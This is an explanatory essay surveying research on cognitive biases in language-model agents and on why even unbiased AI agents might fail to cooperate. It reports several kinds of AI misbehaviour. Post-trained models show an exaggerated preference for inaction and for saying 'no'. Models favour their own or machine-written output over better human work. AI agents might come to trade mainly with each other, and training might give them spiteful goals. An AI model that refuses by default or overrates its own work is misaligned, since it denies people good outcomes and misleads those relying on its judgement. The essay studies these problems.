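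The two routes can mix, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama leaned towards words about agency, and those built on Google's Gemma towards words about communion, or connection with others. Training on more comparisons from raters narrowed the gap, but in one kind of reward model it was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons.

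A model might even learn a bias from text that warns against it. Psychology papers describe people's choices in detail and then call them errors, and a model could learn to make the same choices without learning that they are errors.

### Two currencies and a coin toss

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether models copy human behaviour when they have no good reason to. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 that are now several generations old. They ran each model 100 times on each version of a task, with no memory of earlier runs.

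In the first study, the models read about two currencies of the same country, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In half of the runs, they also read that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other half, the names were swapped. The models then chose between a lottery, which paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a certain payment of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies. They took the certain payment more often when it came in the popular currency, by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention in psychology. The popular currency affected the choice in 37.5 per cent of runs when the payment was 10, equal to the value of the lottery, and in 17 per cent when it was 5, half that value.

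Copying of this kind could be sensible, because people who keep giving up money for Tenits may know something about them. That reason didn't apply in the second study, where people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas and 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally and wanted more money would choose the same way. The choices show only that people value a Tana at no more than about 1.015 Tenits. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, by 0.72 standard deviations. This effect is about as strong as the first, which the researchers give as 0.61 in their results and as 0.82 when they compare the two studies. In every run, GPT-4o treated the choices in its written answer as evidence that people liked one currency better.

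The third study was about loss aversion. The models read about an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them an amount from $2 to $7. In one version the people were loss averse, and about 60 per cent refused to risk $5 to win $6, although the bet is worth 50 cents on average. In the other version they were gain seeking, and 65 per cent accepted even a toss that would win or lose them $6. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. The sample size should matter, because even if people in general were evenly divided on a bet, at least 26 of 43 would refuse it by chance roughly one time in nine. The models then chose whether to accept the same bets themselves.

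Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised the answers with a loss-aversion coefficient, which measures how heavily a loss counts relative to an equal gain. A coefficient of 1 means that the two count equally. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 against a possible gain of $6 but refuses a possible loss of $5, its coefficient lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and they took the midpoint, 1.35.

In the last study, they had each model read the abstract of one of three real papers on human loss aversion before deciding on the bets. Researchers dispute how large this aversion is. Alexander Brown and colleagues pooled 150 studies in 2024 and put the human coefficient at 1.96. In the same year, Lukasz Walasek and colleagues put it at 1.31 from 17 studies. In 2025, Yechiam and Dana Zeif re-analysed the larger collection. For bets with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order, they got 1.07,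 which was not statistically distinguishable from no loss aversion.

| What the model read first | GPT-4o's coefficient | Qwen 2.5's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

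The abstracts affected how many bets the models accepted, and Walasek's middle estimate led to a middling number. The size of the sample made no significant difference. GPT-4o accepted 105 per cent more bets after the abstract reporting 1.07 than after the one reporting 1.96, while for Qwen the difference was only 9 per cent. Without a paper, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09. When it read the papers in full, the coefficient ranged from 1.08 to 1.52, and the model's error was largest after the paper that described the largest human error.

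The test with abstracts is weaker evidence of blind copying than it looks, because the prompt told the models to use only the information supplied, and a model that obeyed had little else to base its answer on. The study of the two currencies gave no such instruction, so it is more convincing. Copying was also limited when GPT-4o decided on all the bets together. The reported behaviour then changed its answers only where the gain equalled the loss, so copying cost nothing. In all these studies, the models copied from a prompt. Training on similar text plausibly has a similar effect, but testing that requires changing the training.

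### The stage at which bias enters

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They generated hundreds of problems, each with and without the feature that misleads people. A model's bias score is the share of problems on which it picks the option a biased person would favour when the feature is present, minus the share when it is absent. A model that picks that option 90 per cent of the time with the feature and 70 per cent without it scores 0.2.

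People tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. On choices like this, the pretrained GPT-3 scored 0.00 for bias towards the certain option. A successor trained to follow instructions scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. The score for Mistral, a small open model, rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction training. When asked whether an argument's conclusion followed, the tuned models were also much more likely to judge by whether the conclusion was believable.

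This evidence suggests that post-training creates the biases, but a model can also score low on bias because it barely responds to the content of a problem. In one set of tests, GPT-3 nearly always picked whichever option came last. And when the researchers showed the pretrained Mistral a few examples of the question format, with unrelated content, its score for bias toward sure outcomes rose from 0.03 to 0.31. The bias may have been there already, hidden by the model's trouble with the format. But the other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

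In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on bias. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, three times on each of two sets of instructions, then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. The bias profiles grouped more tightly by pretrained model than by instructions, which is evidence against the instructions being the main source of bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean tighter groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instructions 0.028 and at random 0.014.

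A score of 0.104 still indicates loose groups, so most of the variation had other causes. OLMo and T5 also differ in their internal design, and the swap cannot separate the effect of design from that of the text. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other people showed the same pattern, which eases this concern because those two designs are much more alike. But the controlled swap covered only instruction data and did not test training on human ratings, the step at which the score for the pull of certainty had risen from 0.24 to 0.67 in GPT-3's successors.

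Moral choices provide the clearest case of a bias that post-training enlarged. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. People often show omission bias, judging harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The models showed it more strongly. The gap was plainest in dilemmas about helping others, such as whether to leave a hated job that benefits many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant leaving things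 as they were.

Cheung and her co-authors found the same preference for inaction in two further studies, one of which used everyday quarrels from Reddit. They also found that the models tended to answer "no" to a question regardless of its wording. People barely show this tendency, so it is hard to call it inherited.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version that Meta had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. The exaggerated bias therefore apparently came from training on what people and companies approve of in a chatbot, since training on what people do did not produce it. One comparison within one family of models can't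 settle the matter, but the result is consistent with how a reward model can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit. People may consider advice to leave things alone prudent even when they would have acted themselves.

Post-training can strengthen particular biases and still make a model less like people overall. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted them. Pretrained models did better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have grown from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. The post-trained models gave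 more consistent answers, but this did not fully explain the gap.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a sharper divide between pretrained and post-trained models in games. The study used 120 pairs of models, one pretrained and one post-trained, and compared how well each predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The pretrained model did better in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. In games played only once, where people stay closer to the textbook solution, the post-trained model did better about four times as often as the pretrained one. It also did better in the first round of the repeated games, but lost its lead as the players built up a history. The pretrained models seem to have absorbed more of how people repay kindness and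 retaliate, which matters for cooperation. But a model that predicts how people play won't necessarily play that way itself.

### "We are" and "They are"

Favouritism towards one's own group is a good test of whether models inherit human biases, because researchers can measure it in both the training text and the model. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Among the models that could simply continue the phrase, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". In human sentences from the web collections that developers use for pretraining, these figures were 68 and 70 per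 cent. Most individual models did not differ significantly from the human average.

A match between model and text is only a correlation, so the team also changed the text. They trained several older models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a positive sentence after "We are" rose from 86 to 361 per cent above those after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" rose from 83 to 550 per cent above those after "We are". With the smallest version of GPT-2, they repeated the training after removing every positive sentence about the writer's own side and every negative one about the other. Both biases fell to about their original level or below it. This is the most direct evidence that a bias in text becomes a bias in the model, although the models were small and the experiment changed only later training, because redoing pretraining would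 have been too expensive.

Training on human preferences tended to reduce favouritism and hostility but apparently increased omission bias. This may be because raters and developers readily recognise contempt for outsiders as a fault but see a preference for doing nothing as caution.

A model that completes "We are" in a partisan voice does not necessarily treat outsiders unfairly. Later work therefore puts AI agents into arbitrary groups, as Tajfel did with schoolboys, and observes how they behave. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites two such studies by Messi Lee from the same year, one on a human-like bias towards the agents' own group and the other on a bias in trust that standard tests of behaviour miss. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that in all the published studies its researchers could find, the deciding agent gave up nothing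 by favouring its group, because it divided points between two others and kept none. Tajfel's schoolboys also divided money between other people, so the comparison with them is fair, but these studies do not show how much an agent would give up for its group. When the researchers had eight agents play repeatedly, the influence of earlier rounds grew over as many as 20 rounds before levelling off. This suggests that some of what looks like group loyalty may be a response to how others have behaved.

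### Memory, role-play or disposition

A model can answer like a person without being disposed to choose like one, which weakens this view. It may recognise a famous problem and repeat the famous answer. It may also respond as if asked to play a typical human, especially if the prompt gives it a name, a job and a history. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) studies group favouritism in agents with such assigned personas, because researchers use them to simulate societies. In those simulations, a biased agent may represent people accurately, but its bias is poor evidence of how the same model would negotiate on someone's behalf.

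Newly written questions deal with part of the problem, because a model can't have memorised their exact wording. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 new tests of 30 biases to evaluate 20 models, and the study that swapped instruction data drew most of its biases from this collection. A model could still recognise a familiar kind of question in a new setting. Comparing versions with and without the misleading feature doesn't prevent this, because that feature makes the problem recognisable.

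A stronger design tests for an answer that differs from the one a model would remember. No textbook contains Tenits and Tanas. Textbooks do describe people as loss averse, but Qwen's loss-aversion coefficient fell below 1 after it read about gain-seeking people, which recall of the textbook cannot explain. Role-play might explain it, because a model could take a description of other people's choices as a hint about how to answer. Asking for advice makes role-play less likely, and in the moral dilemmas the models preferred inaction both when giving advice and when standing in for a person.

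Tests also need to vary details that should not matter. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. A study that always puts the human-like answer in the same position may be measuring a tendency to choose that position.

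Models are less able to rely on standard answers in tasks where they must learn from results. In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. If each item costs $3 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, the best order is 225, because the shop should order enough to meet demand with a probability of (12 − 3)/12, or 75 per cent. People tend to order too little when the margin is high, as it is here, and too much when it is low. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, ran the problem over many rounds with GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model. All three erred in the same direction as people, GPT-4 by up to 70 per cent more, although GPT-4o came close to the best orders.

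The models kept making the errors even when the researchers gave them the formula, and the researchers blame the models' architecture. But a habit copied from text could also persist despite this help. Models copied loss aversion even from papers that called it a bias, which suggests that such habits can survive correction. GPT-4o's good results are also hard to explain if the architecture sets a fixed limit, since GPT-4o is broadly the same kind of system as GPT-4.

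*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports a learning bias that models are less likely to have picked up as a stock answer. Suppose a chooser compares A, which pays 4, with B, which pays 2, and compares C, which pays 10, with D, which pays 12. A chooser who remembers only that A was the better of its pair and C the worse will later choose A over C and get 6 less. Models that learned from past outcomes tended to make such choices, as people do. Preliminary tests found the same bias in models without post-training, which is consistent with it originating in pretraining. But in earlier work by the same team, telling the models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

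## The view that machines have different biases of their own

People rely on mental shortcuts because they have short lives, small memories and only slow ways of sharing what they know. A model can copy these shortcuts from human text without needing them. Some researchers conclude that a machine with different limits will make different mistakes, even if it also copies human ones.

### Shortcuts and the limits behind them

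Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human thinking to three limits: people must learn within a lifetime, they have one brain of fixed capacity, and they cannot copy its contents into someone else's. Machines need not share these limits. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on over 400 billion fragments of text, roughly what a person would say by talking without a break for 5,000 years, and engineers can copy what one system has learned straight into another. These differences also affect how people and computers solve a Rubik's cube. A computer can look up a solution of at most 20 moves in a very large table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

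Griffiths and the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best use of the computation it has, even if its answers are biased. In 2018 they and two colleagues applied the idea to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to the number a person started from. Suppose a person's first guess is 100 too low and each moment of thought halves the remaining error. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 5 points for each moment of thought. The first four moments reduce the error by 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. A fifth would reduce it by only about 3, so the person should stop, still 6.25 too low. If each moment of thought lost the person only 0.1 points, they should continue until the error was about 0.2. The same sensible policy therefore produces a noticeable bias in a slow thinker and almost none in a fast one.

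The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that many mental shortcuts aren't errors. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person can go down a list of clues, such as whether each has a team in the top football league, and decide on the first clue that separates them. In 1999 Gigerenzer and two colleagues tried this rule on 20 prediction problems. It was right about 71 per cent of the time on new cases, against 68 per cent for a standard statistical method that weighed all the clues. The statistical method had partly fitted chance patterns in small samples. This problem shrinks with more data, so a shortcut that helps people may not help a machine that has enough data.

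This argument is more useful for predicting which human errors a machine could avoid than which new ones it will make, because to predict new errors we need to know what shaped the machine. Griffiths also expects machines to resemble people where they face similar limits, such as when software has to adapt to a new user from a few examples.

### Errors that come from predicting text

Pretraining is an obvious possible source of biases specific to language models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Every coded message has exactly one solution, however likely or unlikely that text is. GPT-4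 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the solution was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

How common the task was also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, though both are equally hard to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-place shift, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from a 12-place shift.

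Favouring common words is correct under Bayes' rule when the evidence is unclear, as when a reader faces a smudged word. It only causes errors when decoding a cipher, because the evidence there is clear.

Training for reasoning reduced the problem without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher fell from 92 per cent for the most likely solutions to 47 per cent for the least likely. It handled most rare tasks about as well as common ones, but did worse on the rare ones when the researchers made the tasks harder. The model is now two years old, and the gap may be much smaller in its successors.

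None of these studies involved negotiation, but the same bias could hinder cooperation. Unusual agreements are often valuable because they suit what two particular parties want. An AI agent that favours likely text might change an odd delivery schedule back to the standard one, or a 29-day deadline to 30 days. GPT-4 made this kind of error when it counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears more often in text.

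### A taste for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour things described by other models. They took human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human text to a list of features, so that the new description would contain the same facts. The five models then chose between the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick the first option.

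| Item described by GPT-4 | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

Human judges were included to rule out the possibility that GPT-4 simply writes better descriptions. If the machine text revealed a better product, people should have favoured it as well. But there were only 13 human judges, all research assistants, and six judged each kind of item. Yu (2025), in the published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, adds that amateur sellers' descriptions may simply be less polished, and that the models may be responding to style without recognising who wrote what. Descriptions by expert human writers would make a fairer comparison. The gap for products is too wide for the small panel to explain easily, but the gaps for papers and films are less certain.

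Laurito and colleagues expect that if AI assistants screen job applications or suppliers' offers, people will face a "gate tax", the price of a model good enough to write their pitch. They also describe a more speculative danger, that AI agents will gradually come to trade mostly with each other. In both cases, a person with a good offer could lose a deal that would have benefited both sides.

A model might also favour its own writing over that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested for this in the same data. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8 per cent of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5 per cent. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, though the study would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points.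 Żatuchin discloses running a company with a commercial interest in the answer, but the counts are public. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models overrate their own work in at least one setting. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, none met the standard for employees on any task, and models preferred their own output to better human work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

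Comparing a model's work with a person's cannot show whether the model prefers its own work or machine work in general. In the earlier research that Żatuchin reviews, one team found that models give higher marks to predictable text whoever wrote it, which would make self-preference another result of training on prediction. Another found that rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. A third team found that strong models' preference for their own answers to checkable questions was mostly justified, because the answers were right. The preference was not justified in Epoch's case, where the human work was better. An AI agent with this bias would be a poor partner in a joint project, since it would discard a colleague's better plan and give people less reason to offer another.

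### Expecting too much reason from people

In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices would average 50, so a player who expects them should say 33. A player who expects others to say 33 should say 22, and so on down. After k steps of this reasoning the guess is

50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which approaches 0, the only choice that survives if everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of everyone else.

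*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues gave such games to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. People stop early in these games, and human players had averaged 36.73, less than one step down from 50. The models' averages ranged from 2.80, about seven steps down, to 22.24, about two steps down.

A guess of 2.80 is good only if the other players average about 4. Against the human players, the winning number would have been about 24.5, so a model that guessed 2.80 would have overestimated them badly, while one that guessed 22.24 would have come close to winning. Models therefore vary a great deal in how far they overestimate people. Some of the low guesses may not reflect any belief about opponents, since a model could simply be giving the textbook answer of zero or something near it. The models did adapt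 to their instructions, choosing higher numbers when told to play as someone angry or unreflective. In the two-player version they played low numbers, but none of them gave the easy argument that 0 can never lose because the lower number always wins.

Watching people play might correct the mistake, though Teo (2026) doubts it in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. In a ten-round public goods game, Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions level or raised them, whereas people's contributions decline. Teo concludes that the models' assumptions about the other players stay fixed throughout the game. However, each model played with copies of itself, so it never saw people's contributions decline.

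An agent that overestimates how logically people reason could do badly in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. If it expects its partner to follow backward induction, it will defect from the start. Suppose the partner instead cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. With the payoffs given earlier, defecting for ten rounds earns the agent 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns it 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. The partner also does worse in the first case, with 9 points instead of 27.

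### The same total from different rules

Models can also match people's results while choosing differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) recreated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. One version had 625 players on a grid, each with four neighbours. In each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all four or to defect against all four. Two neighbours who cooperated got 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and players otherwise got nothing. The prompts called the choices green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

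Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human totals. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then settled. On the grid, the model's agents cooperated 29 per cent of the time on average, and people 37 per cent. But people differed more from one another, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points against 7 for the agents. After an agent had defected, its neighbours' cooperation also had the opposite effect from the one seen in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group more like the human one in some respects, but the agents' decision rules still didn't match people's.

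Matching totals are weak evidence of a shared bias because very different rules can produce them. In one group on the grid, 40 per cent of members might always cooperate while the rest never do. In another, each member might cooperate with a probability equal to the share of neighbours who did so last time. If the second group started at 40 per cent, it would stay there on average. A few newcomers who always cooperate would change nobody in the first group but would gradually raise cooperation in the second. A bias is a feature of how someone chooses in given circumstances, which the total does not show. The researchers also picked Llama 4 from nine candidates because its totals fitted best, so some agreement was to be expected.

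### Human biases in disguise

Biases that differ from ours can still come from humans. Laurito and colleagues concede that models may prefer machine-written text because of ordinary social prejudice. Human prose often carries signs of the writer's class, nationality or education, which model prose mostly lacks. A model that has learned to mark people down for such signs would favour machine text even if it had no bias towards machines themselves. This is plausible, since Hu and colleagues showed that models absorb hostility to outsiders from text. The low guesses in the number game could also come from human writing, because economists wrote the textbooks in which players reason perfectly.

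One reply is that models' preference for AI-written text has a new effect on people, wherever it came from. A human buyer reading the same two product descriptions usually picks the one a person wrote, so a seller who writes without AI loses only when a model chooses. But the remedy depends on the source of the preference. If the source is prejudice, removing the social markers from human descriptions should weaken the preference. If models favor predictable text, the preference should persist until the human text becomes more predictable. Laurito and colleagues recommend studying what the preference consists of, beginning with an analysis of style.

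The cipher errors are harder to explain as human ones, although people also read what they expect to see and often miss misprints. Someone counting letters along the alphabet with a pencil finds 12 places about as easy as 13. GPT-4 has trouble with 12 because that cipher appears less often online than the 13-place one, a difference that matters only to a system that learned from that text.

### Systematic or merely erratic

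Some of what looks like machine bias may have no consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a mean squared error of 9, all from bias, so it scores 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, all from variance, so it scores 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so it scores 4/13, or about 0.31. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used an equivalent formula for probabilities.

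The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could by itself explain this pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more erratic, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become less consistent as the models grew, but that trend was noisy.

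An erratic partner causes different problems from a biased one. Someone who knows that an agent favours machine-written offers can have a model write the offer, but there is no such remedy for an agent that accepts an offer on one run and refuses it on the next. Averaging o4-mini's answers in groups reduced the variance in proportion to the size of the group but left the bias unchanged. Averaging is less useful when an agent signs a contract or sends a threat, because it usually gets only one attempt.

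These results come from tasks with a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not aimed the models at the wrong one. They worry that when training does aim models at the wrong target, systematic error will come to dominate as the models improve, because greater capability reduces the other errors but does not correct the target.

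## The view that unbiased agents would still fail to cooperate

Two sides can judge everything correctly and still end up in a fight that leaves both worse off. Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in the case of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever result the war produced. Leaders may fight anyway because they misjudge their chances, or because soldiers and citizens bear the losses for them. Fearon sets those explanations aside and asks why rational leaders who take all the losses into account might still fail to reach a deal. His answers don't depend on specifically human traits, so they could apply to AI agents as well.

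### A prize worth 100

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide however they like. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize, fighting costs each side 10, and A wins with probability 0.6. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. As long as the two sides agree on the odds and can divide the prize freely, the range is as wide as the combined costs of war, here 20. It is wider if they dislike risk.

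Now suppose each side believes it would win with probability 0.7. Each expects 60 from war, and no split of 100 gives both sides 60. A little overconfidence would not have ruled out a deal, because settling saves both sides the costs of war. In this example, the range of splits that both sides prefer to war disappears only when their two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

Two unbiased sides can arrive at the same estimates as two overconfident ones. Suppose the armies are evenly matched, but a secret weapon would raise its owner's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75. Both sides have one, and each thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other has one too, in which case the weapons cancel out. Each side then correctly estimates its own chance of winning as 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

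Both causes can operate at once, so removing the bias may not be enough. If overconfidence accounts for 0.05 of each side's 0.7 estimate, removing it leaves each side expecting 55 from war, and together they still want 110.

### Why they can't just compare notes

Secrets are only part of Fearon's explanation, because rational sides would have a reason to share them. If A and B revealed their weapons, both would put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and any split that gave A between 40 and 60 would be better for both than war. But a side without a secret weapon would gain by claiming to have one, so the other side can't trust the claim alone. A side that does have one may lose its advantage by proving it.

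Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing its plans would have made it harder for Japan to win. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan decided to attack.

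Signals are easier to believe when a bluffer is less likely to send them. A bluffing government might hesitate to mobilise its troops, largely because mobilisation could start a war, so the most convincing signals are often dangerous.

War can break out even when both sides agree about who would win. Suppose, as before, that A wins with probability 0.6, but that only B knows whether war would cost B 10 or 30. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the figure is 30, and can make one final demand. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case, but will fight over a demand for 90 if its costs are low. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average, so A makes it and runs a 40 per cent risk of war, although neither side has a mistaken belief.

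However, better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in many long civil wars, the fighters keep fighting even after they know each other's strength and determination well. Similarly, British leaders in 1939 became less willing to accommodate Hitler because they had become surer of what he wanted. Powell concludes that missing information can't fully explain war.

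### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second answer is that a deal may be available but impossible to enforce. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 this year and another next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. B would win a war now with probability 0.7, but next year with probability only 0.2. If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A can give it at most 100 this year and will need to offer it only 10 next year, because war will then be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. B therefore attacks, since waiting would bring it at most 110.

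A deal that gave B 100 this year and 40 next year would be better for both sides than war. B would get 140 instead of 130, and A would get 60 instead of an expected 50. But once A is strong, it will have no reason to hand over the 40, and B knows this. B fights because it expects to do badly under peace next year, even though it judges A's character correctly and has no need to fear an attack.

A large advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first and 0.45 if B attacked first, then A needs at least 65 to prefer peace and B needs at least 45, so no split satisfies both. Fearon thinks cases this extreme are rare, since European states in 1914 had lived for years with the weapons that supposedly made a first strike irresistible. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the bargaining range, which leaves less room for mistakes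 and bluffs.

He finds the third answer, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but the other claimant could accept money, or the two could draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisibility is really another commitment problem. If A and B can't divide their prize, they could hold a draw that A wins with probability 0.6. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war would be worth only 50 to A and 30 to B. But whoever lost the draw would be left with nothing and could still do better by going to war, so the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

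### Clashing demands and conflict-prone goals

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's work to classify the ways artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, might end up in costly conflict. The classification covers agents that maximise expected utility, and he believes it is complete apart from a few implausible cases. It includes private information and the inability to commit, as well as two problems that Fearon's explanations mostly leave out.

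One reason unbiased agents might fail to cooperate is that they may commit themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B are evenly matched rivals for a prize worth 100, and war is worth 40 to each. Each can commit to demanding 55 before it knows what the other has done. If neither commits, they split the prize equally. If only one does, it gets 55 and the other accepts 45. If both do, they fight. When each side commits half the time, committing and not committing are both worth 47.5 on average, so neither side can gain by changing its policy. They therefore go to war one time in four, even though both know the odds exactly.

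The other problem is what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences. An agent might value harm to its rival, want to punish it indefinitely for refusing a settlement, or enjoy taking risks. In the first example, A needed at least 50 to prefer peace. If A is spiteful and subtracts B's gains from its own, it needs at least 60. If B is equally spiteful, giving A exactly 60 is the only split that neither would fight to avoid, and the slightest disagreement about the odds would eliminate it. Training for consistency would not remove this kind of spite, because it is already consistent.

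Developers could accidentally give AI systems spiteful goals. Clifton notes that rewarding an agent in training for beating its opponents gives it a reason to hurt them even when doing so also hurts the agent. Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for how spite evolved in animals.

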